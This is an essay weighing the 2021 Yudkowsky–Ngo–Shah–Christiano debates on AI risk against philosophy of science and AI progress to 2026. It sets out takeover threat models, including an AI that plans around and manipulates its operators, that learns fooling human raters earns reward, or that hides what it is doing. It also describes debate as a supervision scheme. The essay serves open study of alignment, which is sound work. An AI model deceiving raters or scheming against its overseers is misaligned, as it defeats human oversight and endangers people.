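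In his written reply, Ngo said he first had to ask whether the abstraction, which Yudkowsky had in his head but he did not, made sense at all. When Yudkowsky told him that something was a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that something was a prediction of reflexivity. Soros's theory of reflexivity holds that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets, which then change the beliefs. Ngo said he would feel the same if a complexity theorist told him that something was a prediction of self-organization. He thought that outside a few very special cases, ideas like these are too poorly defined to support robust predictions about anything.

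Ngo cared about predictions because they helped him tell crisp abstractions from "evocative metaphors", much as asking for a bet can expose an explanation made up after the event. He would have preferred a full explanation of consequentialism, but Yudkowsky had said he couldn't give one, so Ngo looked for impressive advance predictions instead. He did not think Soros could produce any.

In another comment, Ngo wrote that expected utility is well defined in very limited artificial settings. Asking him how it goes wrong for AI, he said, was a little like asking how fluid dynamics goes wrong for the economy, where money flows and markets can be turbulent. He admitted that he was exaggerating, because he did think there was something very important in consequentialism. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain what it was in a way that someone with only a metaphor could not.

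One reader of the log proposed the kind of prediction he wanted. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and back again, and running the full cycle uses energy. A cell that ran both reactions at once would resemble the agent that pays to trade in a circle, so utility theory predicts that the cell will suppress one of them. More generally, biologists should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

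The reader had seen no data on this and offered it as an advance prediction. If biologists found an exception, the reader expected them to discover that the apparently wasteful reaction had a useful function they had missed. If they looked and found no such function, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Ngo called this very useful, and thought gathering more examples like it was among the most promising ways to narrow the gap between Yudkowsky's understanding of consequentialism and most other people's. So a defender of expected utility could give Ngo what he wanted in a few paragraphs, without waiting for AGI. If the prediction came true, it would show that people can apply the theory precisely outside economics. It would be much weaker evidence about whether an AI that does good science will resist its operators, since a system can use its resources efficiently without having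 aims beyond its task.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about Ngo's safeguard. They contrast prediction with accommodation, in which a scientist builds a theory to fit known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when predicted than when accommodated.

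Predictivism is puzzling because it isn't obvious why it should matter whether a theory came before or after a fact it explains. The theory either implies the fact or doesn't, whichever came first. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers still commonly used the date to distinguish prediction from accommodation, and argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own.

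In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober distinguish prediction from accommodation by whether the theorist used the observation in forming the theory, not by when the observation was made. They see overfitting as the danger of accommodation. Given ten measurements, someone can always find a curve with ten adjustable numbers that passes exactly through all of them. It will often miss the eleventh badly, because it fits the errors in the data as well as the pattern. A straight line that passes near all ten may do much better. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist's way of doing it doesn't guard against overfitting.

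Their account gives Yudkowsky a good reply. As he described it to Ngo, expected utility is a few plain claims about wanting, expecting and choosing, which would leave it much less room to fit errors in the data than a curve with ten adjustable numbers. If so, there is nothing wrong with basing it on facts that everybody already knew.

The theory doesn't specify what an agent values, so the person applying it can choose whatever values fit the agent's behaviour. If the agent turns down money, they can suppose it values its honour more. If it then accepts a new offer, they can suppose it values its honour at slightly less than that offer. These assumptions act like the adjustable numbers, and a simple theory that needs a new one for every case can overfit as badly as a complicated theory. To guard against this, they can infer the values from some of the agent's choices and test them against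 the rest, as a biologist would have to do with the bacteria.

The philosopher Clark Glymour made much the same complaint about a theory closely related to expected utility. *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour 1980) examines the theory that good scientists hold degrees of belief in their hypotheses and revise them by the rules of probability. Glymour found that people can almost always make a particular inference fit this theory by choosing suitable degrees of belief, but that "we learn nothing from this agreement".

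Yudkowsky had also built his theory from his main evidence, natural selection and human intelligence. He knew of both before he grasped the general idea, so the theory accommodated them rather than predicted them, whether a prediction must concern facts not yet known or only facts not used to build the theory. He may still have been careful not to overfit, but outsiders can't check that. A successful prediction would have given them a reason to trust him without checking.

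Ngo drew this distinction in the comments. He wrote that Yudkowsky should certainly trust his own intuitions, but Ngo was asking what other people should believe if they had no time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions. Glymour similarly argued that Bayesian rules describe how one person learns, whereas an argument is supposed to persuade anyone who knows the premises.

### Facts that everyone already knew

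Some of the best arguments in science rest on evidence that was known before the theory it supports. Glymour points out that Copernicus argued from observations made over thousands of years, and that Newton argued for gravity from laws Kepler had already established. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity with a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Other physicists found this argument very persuasive, and Glymour thinks that without it the British would probably not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition to test the theory.

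Taken literally, Bayes' rule makes such arguments worthless. For a theory T and evidence e, it says:

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) ÷ P(e)

If everyone already knows that evidence e is true, then P(e) and P(e given theory T) are both 1. Bayes' theorem then makes P(T given e) equal to P(T), so the drift of Mercury's orbit should have left the probability of general relativity unchanged. This is the problem of old evidence. Glymour called the result absurd and blamed the Bayesian account.

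One common solution is to ask how likely the evidence would have seemed to someone who did not yet know it. Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* explains the usual Bayesian version, in which people pretend that all the hypotheses were around from the start. Glymour doubted that real scientists could do this. Urbain Le Verrier computed Mercury's drift in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both used an approximation that might have created the whole effect, and Eric Doolittle removed that doubt only in 1912, by using a different method. So a physicist in 1915 would have had trouble deciding which earlier state of knowledge to imagine.

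Another repair is to say that scientists do learn something new, namely that the theory implies the old fact. Glymour partly agreed, because he thought what matters is discovering a connection between the theory and the evidence, but he did not think implication alone was enough. The philosopher Colin Howson argues that repairs of this kind cannot work, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning has a straightforward solution without them.

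The participants in this dispute disagree about the mechanism, but none of them wants to give up Einstein's argument. Yudkowsky was therefore right that already known facts can justify trusting a theory. Ngo had conceded this during the exchange when he said that fitting previous data is important evidence for a theory.

Old evidence counts for much only if rival theories don't explain it equally well. The drift in Mercury's orbit strongly supported Einstein's theory because his theory gave the right amount, while Newton's could not account for it. The fact that people want some things more than others does little to support any one account of the mind, because nearly every account implies it, including those on which an AI could do useful science without scheming against its operators.

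Yudkowsky's remark about rolling down hills was an answer to this. If we consider all the ways minds might have been, ordinary human choices strongly favour his theory. But Ngo did not believe in creatures that want to roll down hills. Both men had ruled those out from familiar facts long before they met, and were arguing about the possibilities that remained.

The Apollo programme is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that abilities spread widely, because someone who expected abilities to stay close to the tasks that shaped them would not have expected a moon landing. But we can't tell from it how much of the spread came from the structure of individual minds and how much from culture, which Ngo thought explained a good part of the human leap.

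### Why the same events can leave two people far apart

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (March 2024) defends his side with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. The scheme's spokesperson boasts that every past investor got back 144% of their money after two years. An epistemologist warns that the scheme will collapse but can't say whether that will happen in the next two years, and the spokesperson calls the warning unfalsifiable.

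The epistemologist replies with the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. A single toss can refute the second theory but not the first, yet that is no reason to believe that every coin in the street always lands heads. It is convenient when a theory is easy to falsify, but some true beliefs are not, so people still have to argue about how the world probably is.

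An untestable theory can still be true, and Ngo had not claimed otherwise. But the coin example also shows that a theory gains support when its risky predictions come true. Each head doubles the odds of the always-heads theory against the fair-coin theory, so ten heads in a row multiply them by 1,024, even though the fair-coin theory is consistent with every toss.

When two theories assign almost the same probabilities to everything, neither can gain much credibility from what happens. Suppose the events of some five-year period were 80% likely on the moderates' view and 70% likely on the pessimists'. A pessimist who initially gave the moderates' view a 10% chance multiplies 0.10 by 0.80 to get 0.08, and 0.90 by 0.70 to get 0.63. The pessimist's new probability for the moderates' view is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.63), or about 11%. For a moderate who began at 90%, the same steps give 0.72 ÷ (0.72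 + 0.07), or about 91%.

Both people followed Bayes' rule exactly and neither is being stubborn, yet they began 80 percentage points apart and are still almost 80 points apart. The evidence multiplied each person's odds by only 80/70, or about 1.14, which is too little to move either of them far. If every later period went the same way, with each result independent of the others, their estimates would slowly converge.

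| Five-year periods with this result | Pessimist's probability for the moderates' view | Moderate's probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 91% |
| 5 | 18% | 95% |
| 17 | 52% | 99% |
| 33 | 90% | 99.9% |

The pessimist would need 85 years to reach even odds on the moderates' view, even if every five-year period produced the result that favors it. If the moderates' view is true, that result should occur only about 80% of the time, and each failure multiplies the odds in its favor by 20/30. At that rate, the pessimist would reach about 50% after 85 periods, or 425 years, with 68 results favoring the moderates' view and 17 against it.

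People can gather evidence faster by asking many questions about the same year, but only if the answers are independent. If twenty benchmarks all rise because the labs bought more chips, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Questions on which the two sides' forecasts differ sharply help much more. Suppose two independent events happen that were each 80% likely on the moderates' view and 20% likely on the pessimists'. A pessimist who had given the moderates' view a 10% chance of being right would then give it 64%.

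Bayesians often reply that enough evidence will eventually bring everyone to the truth, and Glymour examines a theorem of Leonard Savage's that seems to promise this. The theorem requires that no two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible observation, so it can't help before the final year if pessimists and moderates make the same predictions until then. Glymour also found little reassurance in the theorem because it proves only that ideal Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth. Some versions also assume that everyone agrees about which evidence is relevant to which hypothesis, and he saw no reason why they should.

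Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what their theories implied. Suppose a pessimist and a moderate each believe that their own view made the events of the past five years 80% likely and that the other view made them 70% likely. The moderate's confidence in the moderate view rises from 90% to 91%, while the pessimist's confidence in it falls from 10% to 9%. Each has reasoned correctly from their own figures, yet they end up slightly further apart. If both had written down their figures before the five years started, they would have seen that they disagreed about what the theories implied and could have argued about that first. People who work out the figures afterwards get no such warning, and the value of old evidence does not weaken this part of Ngo's case.

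## Who owes the concrete details: plans, stories and probabilities

Moderates such as Ngo asked Yudkowsky for specific predictions from his theory. Yudkowsky asked them to describe one plan, or one future, in enough detail to check. They kept describing ways that things might go well, but he thought the descriptions were too vague for anyone to tell whether they were coherent.

Yudkowsky had no plan of his own. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from early September 2021, an anonymous participant asked how he would reassign researchers if he were their dictator. He replied that his first thought was "I don't know", and he saw no way out through hard work alone. This was consistent with his view that every known route was blocked, but it meant that only the moderates could be faulted for a bad plan.

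### Powerful and harmless by turns

In his draft newsletter summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Shah wished they had spent longer on whether a narrow AI could do alignment research better than people can. Yudkowsky responded on 6 November, in "Shah and Yudkowsky", by asking what on earth that would look like. He said that, in general, the plans of people more optimistic than him stay abstract because any concrete version is much more obviously wrong.

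His example was "an AGI that just helps humans instead of replacing them". When asked how powerful it is, an optimist may picture it handing over complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and say it is powerful enough to save the world. When asked how safe it is, the same optimist may picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem, and say it is very safe. Each answer is true of the system the optimist had in mind, but the two answers describe different systems. Anyone who sticks with the nanotechnology has to imagine megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and will notice that no human could check them.

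Yudkowsky thought the habit of testing ideas on examples was dying out. He retold the story of Feynman sitting in on a class where the professor discussed "essential objects". Feynman asked whether a brick was one. He meant to ask next about the inside of a brick, which nobody can observe because breaking the brick only makes new surfaces, but everyone in the room turned out to have a different idea of what an essential object was.

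Yudkowsky also predicted how people would react to his request. They would think of giving mathematicians hints and realize he would call that too weak. Then they would think of nanotechnology, realize he would call it unsafe, and go back to looking for something abstract to say. Honest people would behave this way if every concrete plan really were too weak or too dangerous, but also if they just expected Yudkowsky to reject whatever they said.

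Shah replied that he did not think the thesis was true of him, though he admitted that he usually speaks abstractly. He suggested that an AI assistant could inspect a neural network, experiment on it, and give its parts names that people understand. It might even rewrite the network as readable Python code, or it could search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which researchers could use for training or testing. Shah thought an AI could learn to connect a network's activity with human concepts without being very general or doing much planning.

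He had also mentioned help with literature reviews. Yudkowsky said that if this were enough to save the world, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on having humans do it. He felt he could produce clever ideas like the other suggestions endlessly. If he had the facilities to test sixty of his own, and the usual 5% worked, he would get three. But he thought better tools for looking inside an AI would only give stronger evidence that it was planning to kill everyone, and no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that training an AI on the inputs where it behaves badly is an attempt to change it.

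Yudkowsky then separated three things that "AIs helping us with alignment" might mean. Brilliant AIs could hand over a textbook from the future, which would be powerful enough but deadly. AIs could help with literature reviews, which would be safe but useless. Or researchers could use clever training tricks to get alleged translations of what a network is doing. This had always been the plan, and he did not expect it to be enough. Shah had definitely meant the training tricks. He agreed that separating these meanings was good, and found it revealing that this had not uncovered their disagreement.

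Shah had one thing in mind throughout and was still more hopeful than Yudkowsky, which counts against the thesis as an explanation of his optimism, but less so as a claim about plans in general, since none of his examples got as far as a pivotal act. Shah had expected Yudkowsky to make that point. He thought they really disagreed about how hard alignment is, and therefore about how much help would be enough.

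### What the dangerous AI wants

Shah had the same complaint about the pessimists. He could easily imagine a hostile AI designing a pathogen or inventing nanotechnology, but he never heard a detailed account of how people came to build that AI or why its aims were bad enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky offered as much detail as Shah wanted, except for any ideas for building AGI that might work and weren't already very obvious.

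Yudkowsky's story began with a system like MuZero, scaled up and trained on video games, text, images, computer puzzles and simple robot tasks. While people argue about whether to let it trade stocks, its researchers keep making it more efficient, and it starts trying to manipulate people. Shah asked what caused that. Yudkowsky said the system had learned to plan from playing games and had learned about humans from their writing, and was now combining the two. Humans affect its results, so it plans around them, much as a program playing Super Mario Brothers plans around Goombas, the game's walking enemies. In the story, DeepMind recognizes the warning sign but can't fix the underlying problem, while AGI becomes easier for everyone else to build.

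Shah accepted most of this, and Tallinn, who was reading along, felt it made more tangible progress than the abstract discussion that followed. But on 13 November Shah returned to the part he found missing. He asked what harmful goal the AI would end up with, and how, if it had also been trained to answer emails and tweets, with users rating its replies.

Yudkowsky guessed that it would be something that happened to go with good scores during training. Being more exact, he said, would be like predicting what humans are like without ever having seen one, knowing only that evolution selects for reproduction. He offered to make up some "weird false specifics". Shah declined because he thought they would be interesting but unlikely to change his mind.

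Each man had therefore given plenty of detail except at the step the other doubted. Shah described tools that stopped short of a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky did not specify his AI's goal. Shah agreed that people might be in danger even if they could not tell good concrete stories about an AI's goals. The same allowance should apply to plans, because even if researchers in 2021 could not describe a successful plan in detail, they might still have found one later.

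### The plan that Shah did describe

Shah next suggested that humans could supervise an AI with another AI's help, and Yudkowsky asked for a concrete version. Shah chose debate, a training scheme in which two copies of a network answer a question and argue about it, and a human judge rewards the better answer. The questions would start with mathematics and matters of fact, move on to ones like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with what to do next to carry out a pivotal act.

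Yudkowsky asked what the humans should do when each AI says that the other's plan is murderous. Shah replied that if the training had carried over perfectly, the arguments should contain a justification of the plan that humans could understand. Yudkowsky flatly disbelieved that AI development would go this way. He said that such strategies had mostly stayed too abstract to count as hypotheses. Shah asked what was missing, since people could already program a "stupidly inefficient version", which he described. Yudkowsky conceded that he had never been able to get Christiano to be as concrete as Shah had already been.

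Yudkowsky now objected that the scheme would be too slow. He did not think an AI trained only on text would be much good at designing nanomachines by the time Living Zero, his name for a successor to MuZero, was ending the world. Shah agreed that the inefficient version of the scheme would be too slow. Months later, he explained that he had ended up defending that version only because Yudkowsky wanted so much detail, and that he would not expect anyone to use it. Yudkowsky's pressure for a concrete plan had moved the discussion away from the plan Shah believed in.

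Shah then asked Yudkowsky to suppose the scheme worked and to name the next failure. Yudkowsky asked what training would have put inside the network to make it good at science. Humans do science by pursuing goals in their heads, such as finding a hypothesis that explains the data, and he suspected the network would need something similar. He thought optimists avoided this worry by not specifying what was inside the network, which reminded him of alchemists hoping for one metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal.

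Shah agreed that an AGI would probably pursue goals of this sort, but he asked why a scientific goal should turn into a plan to take over the world, when it usually doesn't in humans. They then got confused over the word "prediction", which could mean the AI's training task of predicting text or scientists' work of predicting the world. Yudkowsky left for a meal, Shah was about to go to bed, and the conversation ended after a few more messages. In his last message, Shah complained that the argument was circular, because he kept asking why the AI's goals would be bad and being told what a capable AI would do if they were.

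Yudkowsky was unhappy that the series would end with "an unanswered major question", so he later wrote an answer. One reason he gave was that training can produce goals that match the intended one only under familiar conditions, while the AI's abilities carry over much further. Humans, for example, went to the Moon without caring how many descendants it would get them. His other reason was that even perfect training could be fatal. The people who rate an AI's work make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that fooling people earns them.

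These are proper answers, and the one about ratings is quite specific. But Shah had already listed versions of both among the arguments he understood without necessarily accepting. He needed a reason to think they were nearly certain to apply, and more detail about how they work would not have given him one.

### "Not absurd"

In March 2022, when MIRI invited questions about the whole series, a LessWrong user called Vaniver made a related complaint. To Vaniver, Yudkowsky seemed to speak from his mainline, one consistent story of the events he thinks most likely, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd". Vaniver had in mind Ngo's remarks about governments, which seemed designed to offset Yudkowsky's pessimism with equal optimism and gave little idea of what Ngo himself expected.

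Ngo replied that other people look like this to someone who knows more than they do, but also to someone who is overconfident. He thought the roles were reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast the next decade of AI. Vaniver saw a resemblance, with the difference that Yudkowsky often said he had no special knowledge on those questions.

Christiano said he did have a complete picture of the future, in the form of a broad distribution over possible worlds. He felt it could answer far more questions than Yudkowsky's, though only with probabilities. Shah wrote much the same before he had seen Christiano's reply. When Shah says something may happen, he means it happens in a fair share of the futures he thinks possible. He has a mainline about whether rain will wet the pavement, but saw no reason to have one about anything as uncertain as AI. To him, having one sounded like keeping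 one hypothesis and dropping the rest.

Christiano also suggested why talking about mainlines might not help. Any future described in full is improbable, so when Yudkowsky calls a hopeful one unlikely, the other person thinks it is unlikely only because it is so detailed. But Yudkowsky thinks it is unlikely because it breaks one of the strong regularities he believes hold across all possible futures.

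Soares accepted that people can hold many futures in mind, but he worried that they describe these futures by their properties and may lose track of which properties are compatible. His toy case was someone who thinks about evenness and oddness instead of particular numbers, and claims to picture a number that is both. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd would not support the claim. They would need to produce one number with both properties, and would discover that they can't if they tried. Soares thought almost nobody visibly attempted the same exercise for hopeful futures with AGI, and he urged Shah to describe one such future to Yudkowsky "in all its great detail".

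The alignment researcher John Wentworth compared this to a check people can make when they build a mathematical model. They write down the conditions a system should satisfy, then look for one example, even an unlikely one, that satisfies them all. If they find it, the conditions are consistent. Shah agreed that this was very useful, though he would not have called it a mainline, and said he had given a fairly concrete answer every time somebody asked.

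Soares also asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story in which things go well, "full of implausibly concrete details". He particularly wanted to know what people do with the first AGIs, or how they prevent others from using AGI catastrophically. Only Shah answered this request, offering a document he had written a couple of years earlier, probably in one sitting. It dealt mainly with the period before anyone has an AI that could kill everyone. A commenter objected that the document's tools for inspecting AIs might reveal a murderous plan without giving anyone a lasting way to fix the problem. Shah agreed that the document did not address this.

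Shah had not brought up the document before because he thought the disagreement was mostly about the mechanisms underlying intelligence, which it barely discusses. That was a reasonable view, but it meant Soares never got the description of a hopeful world that he wanted. A single consistent story would have answered his charge that almost nobody tries to produce one, even if Yudkowsky had found it very unlikely.

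### Four properties at 70%

An example shows what Soares was worried about. Suppose a good future requires that AIs can do useful alignment research, that humans can check the work, that the leading labs use the results, and that nobody else builds a dangerous AI first. Someone might consider these conditions one at a time and think each is 70% likely, but the chance of getting all four depends on how they are related.

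| Relation between the four properties | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| They all fail in the same futures | 70% |
| They are independent | 24% |
| At least one fails in every future | 0% |

The middle figure is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7. The last case is possible because each of the four properties fails in 30% of futures. Those shares add up to 120%, so together the failures can cover every future.

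If any two of the properties exclude each other, the chance of all four is also zero, but then the original estimates were wrong. Two things that can't both happen can't each be 70% likely, because their probabilities would add up to 140%. A person who gives both figures must have imagined a different future each time, like Yudkowsky's optimist with the two machines. Trying to describe one future with all four properties is a good way to notice the mistake.

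In the discussion hosted by MIRI, Vaniver and Shah disagreed about whether people who multiply separate estimates tend to be too hopeful. Vaniver's example was that half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that a number is both, when the true chance is zero. Shah answered with numbers that are even and divisible by four. Multiplying a half by a quarter gives 12.5%, but the right answer is 25%, since every number divisible by four is even.

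Both also gave real examples. Vaniver cited an analysis of cultured meat in which a larger bioreactor looked better by some standards and a smaller one by others, while hopeful projections assumed progress on every standard at once. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. People had thought that playing the game would take long-range planning, teamwork, an understanding of cause and effect, and several other abilities, and that no algorithm was likely to have them all. A standard training method with a few additions turned out to be enough.

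Vaniver was mainly worried about people searching for a solution, who are more likely to err on the side of optimism. Suppose someone invents ten alignment schemes that all depend on the same fact about the world, which is 10% likely to be true. If they treat the schemes as independent, they will think there is a 65% chance that at least one works, when the chance is at most 10%. Shah agreed that this would be a serious mistake and said he did not reason that way.

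Shah was right that multiplying probabilities can cause errors in either direction. For AI, the direction depends largely on whether the abilities that make a system useful also make it hard to control. Yudkowsky thought they did, but Shah was not convinced, so they could not settle their dispute by calculation.

### When more detail misleads

Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging the more detailed version more probable. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would also break off relations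 that year. On average the second group gave the higher probability, even though the first group's question covered every case in the second's.

Yudkowsky's story about MuZero could mislead people in this way, and so could any hopeful story written for Soares. A vivid account of a stock-trading debate at DeepMind may help a reader see how a disaster could happen, but the disaster should not seem more likely just because it is easier to picture. Wentworth avoids this problem by using the story only to check whether its parts are compatible.

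Refuting one plan also can do little to show that every plan will fail. If ten independent plans each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. Ruling one out lowers this only to 37%. If the same flaw ruins all ten, however, the chance falls to zero. Yudkowsky thought he was usually pointing out a shared flaw, because he considered it almost always a mistake to hope for a system both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world. If so, the moderates needed his argument for that general claim more than they needed another example of a plan that fails.

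### "We can't rule it out"

In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah explained on 7 November what confused him most about the pessimists. He usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving the problems they described, but he did not agree that failing to solve them meant almost certain death. He said an uncharitable explanation would be a "Murphy bias", in which people assume the worst will happen unless they have an ironclad argument for safety. He was claiming only that the plans under discussion were not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe, not that they were safe.

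Yudkowsky replied that the bias runs the other way, because people's expected case usually looks just like their best case. He gave the example of a rocket, where the strains and temperatures are so large compared with what the materials can stand that it will explode unless the engineers get everything right, and the first few will probably explode anyway. Engineers never find that the steel was stronger than they thought and the rocket came back from orbit with fewer scratches than expected. Yudkowsky wanted people to be pessimistic enough that good surprises would be as common as bad ones.

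Soares suggested the moderates would answer that alignment isn't obviously like rocketry and that many things do work out easily. He thought specifics would be more productive, so he proposed that Shah describe a future that goes well and Yudkowsky one that goes badly. Shah found the wider argument too thorny to make progress on and left for the night.

The moderates' reply is good but limited. Engineers know from experience that new rockets tend to explode, whereas nobody in 2021 had tried to align a superhuman AI. The comparison is a reason to take the danger seriously, but Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that alignment is about as unforgiving as rocketry, or more so.

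The burden of proof depends on what someone is trying to justify. "We can't rule out that this is safe" is a terrible reason to build a powerful AI, because the builders are risking everyone's lives and ought to have strong evidence of safety. It is a more reasonable reply to someone who says catastrophe is nearly certain, since that person has to rule out almost every alternative. Likewise, "we can't rule out a catastrophe" may justify great caution, but it can't justify Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

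To answer Yudkowsky, the moderates needed to say how probable their hopes were, because he had never said those hopes were impossible. Ngo recalled that whenever he asked Yudkowsky whether something was impossible, Yudkowsky said it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that the difficulty was getting it right on the first try, when failure kills you. Shah called two of his main hopes "non-trivially probable", which could mean 5% or 40%. If he meant 5%, Yudkowsky could have agreed with him and remained nearly as pessimistic as before.

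## Whether AI progress since 2021 has separated the two views

Few remarks in the 2021 logs include a probability, but many are specific enough to compare with what has happened in the five years since. A remark that came true gets little credit if the other side expected the same thing, so the scores below depend on what both sides expected.

| Statement from 2021 | Who made it | Whom the record favours |
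|---|---|---|
| The world would end before regulators approved the dangerous company's self-driving car | Yudkowsky | Christiano, slightly |
| Coding assistants would improve step by step and greatly speed up programming | Christiano | Christiano, though he guessed far too little revenue |
| Adding more layers would not by itself produce a true AGI | Yudkowsky | Neither |
| Someone would plausibly find designs that make better use of extra computation before AGI | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
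| A long period of AIs that talk well but do poor science would be "quite weird" | Yudkowsky | Neither |
| An AI could prove theorems far beyond human level without goals in the world | Ngo | Ngo, slightly |
| An AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would not act | Yudkowsky | The moderates |

### Cars and code

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build "a true self-driving car", which would be approved for sale a few years after everyone was dead. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use by then. Yudkowsky attributed this disagreement to how soon each of them expected AGI. A few minutes later, he listed self-driving cars among the things people might see within ten years if AGI had not arrived.

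If Yudkowsky meant that nobody would sell driverless transport before the end of the world, he was already wrong. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was also selling driverless rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles. He presumably meant a car that people could buy and send anywhere, and taxis in a few cities don't quite settle whether that will happen. But he had also argued that an AI could not put its cars on the road unless it could manipulate bureaucrats, and Waymo got permission in the ordinary way. Christiano did slightly better, because he expected the cars, while Yudkowsky only allowed that they might come.

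Christiano did better on programming, where he had expected gradual improvement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien describe 2025 as the year when agents such as Claude Code became able to automate software tasks lasting hours. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

Yudkowsky had allowed for both stagnation and a sudden leap. Actual progress fell between the two, where Christiano had put more of his probability. But Christiano badly underestimated revenue. If Codex's revenue had started at his upper limit of $10 million a year and doubled annually, it would have reached $320 million after five doublings. AI companies now earn far more than that from coding, which is some evidence against a smooth curve.

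### More layers, and more time to think

In a discussion with Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky said he suspected that "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a true AGI. He reasoned that training had not given GPT-3 deep enough patterns of problem-solving, and he connected this with what Ngo called its lack of agency. A month later he said GPT-3 had not convinced him that a much larger version, trained on much more data, would match human performance.

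Nobody has run a clean test of this, because the labs did not rely only on adding layers. OpenAI's account of its 2025 mathematics model, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, credits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and "test-time compute scaling", which lets it work longer on each problem. Yudkowsky can say that the labs needed something besides size, while Christiano can say that he always expected designs to keep improving and that these models are still recognizable descendants of GPT-3.

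Yudkowsky deserves more credit for a remark on 4 October. Ngo had objected that in 2021 it was hard to give a neural network more computation as it ran, and he treated this as a reason to doubt that AIs would scale faster than brains. Yudkowsky replied that designs with this weakness are "liable to need better versions invented of them", plausibly before anyone could scale up to general intelligence (Ngo and Yudkowsky). He said only that this was plausible, but test-time compute is such an improvement, and the limitation lasted only a few years.

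Cotra explained the larger disagreement by comparing it to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk (Christiano and colleagues). Christiano thought the kind of AI that could transform the world or kill everyone had already made its first flight by 2021, as a poor prototype that hardly mattered to the economy, and that years of investment would make it powerful. Yudkowsky thought the first flight of AGI was still to come, and that nobody would be able to predict it from the history of earlier machines. Progress since then looks more like what Christiano described, because the systems that now worry both men came from improving the language models of 2021. Yudkowsky could still be right if the final step needs a different sort of machine.

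### Talking well and doing science

In the same October conversation, Yudkowsky said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AGIs that could converse like humans and were ambitious enough to run their own corporations, but were still not much good at science. ChatGPT brought fluent conversation to the public in late 2022. About four years later, in November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026).

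Yudkowsky didn't say how long "a long time" was, and the chatbots of 2023 couldn't run corporations. Four years could be the short gap he expected, or the time the moderates hoped to have for studying AIs that were fluent but not yet brilliant.

Today's models are also far better at research than the person at the tenth percentile whom Ngo and Yudkowsky compared with GPT-3. If these models count as narrow, Ngo was right that narrow AIs would get that far. If they have a good deal of general intelligence, Yudkowsky's doubt hasn't been refuted, but such systems have then existed for some time without the catastrophe. The two never agreed on a test for generality that could settle which description is correct.

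### Theorems without goals

In the first session, Ngo said he could imagine training an AI on mathematical problems until it was "far beyond human level" at proving theorems, without it having goals about the world. Yudkowsky said one version of this was consistent with his model. A shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by learning a vast number of patterns through self-play and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work. Ngo said he meant an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than humans, though perhaps nothing else.

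AI has now produced mathematics that generations of experts could not, without taking over the world. This counts somewhat in Ngo's favor, because he said unprompted that he expected it, while Yudkowsky only allowed for it. But Claude is a general model that also writes software and holds conversations, so it is neither the specialist Ngo described nor the shallow prover Yudkowsky described. A correct proof also doesn't show whether the system that wrote it has goals. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which made the argument easier to handle but is not evidence of what Claude would do if it could escape.

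Ngo also said in 2021 that he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had to do tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments before they could learn to reason. GPT-3 reassured him because it could reason a little but had very little agency. Labs have since used reinforcement learning heavily to make models better at reasoning and at acting on their own. Models did learn to reason from text first, so the condition he gave for becoming less optimistic was not met, but his reason for reassurance applies less to the systems of 2026.

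Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he would be extremely interested if someone could save the world with an AI that only proved theorems. That answer still holds, because nobody has found a way to use a mathematical proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis, to carry out a pivotal act.

### The bets on mathematics

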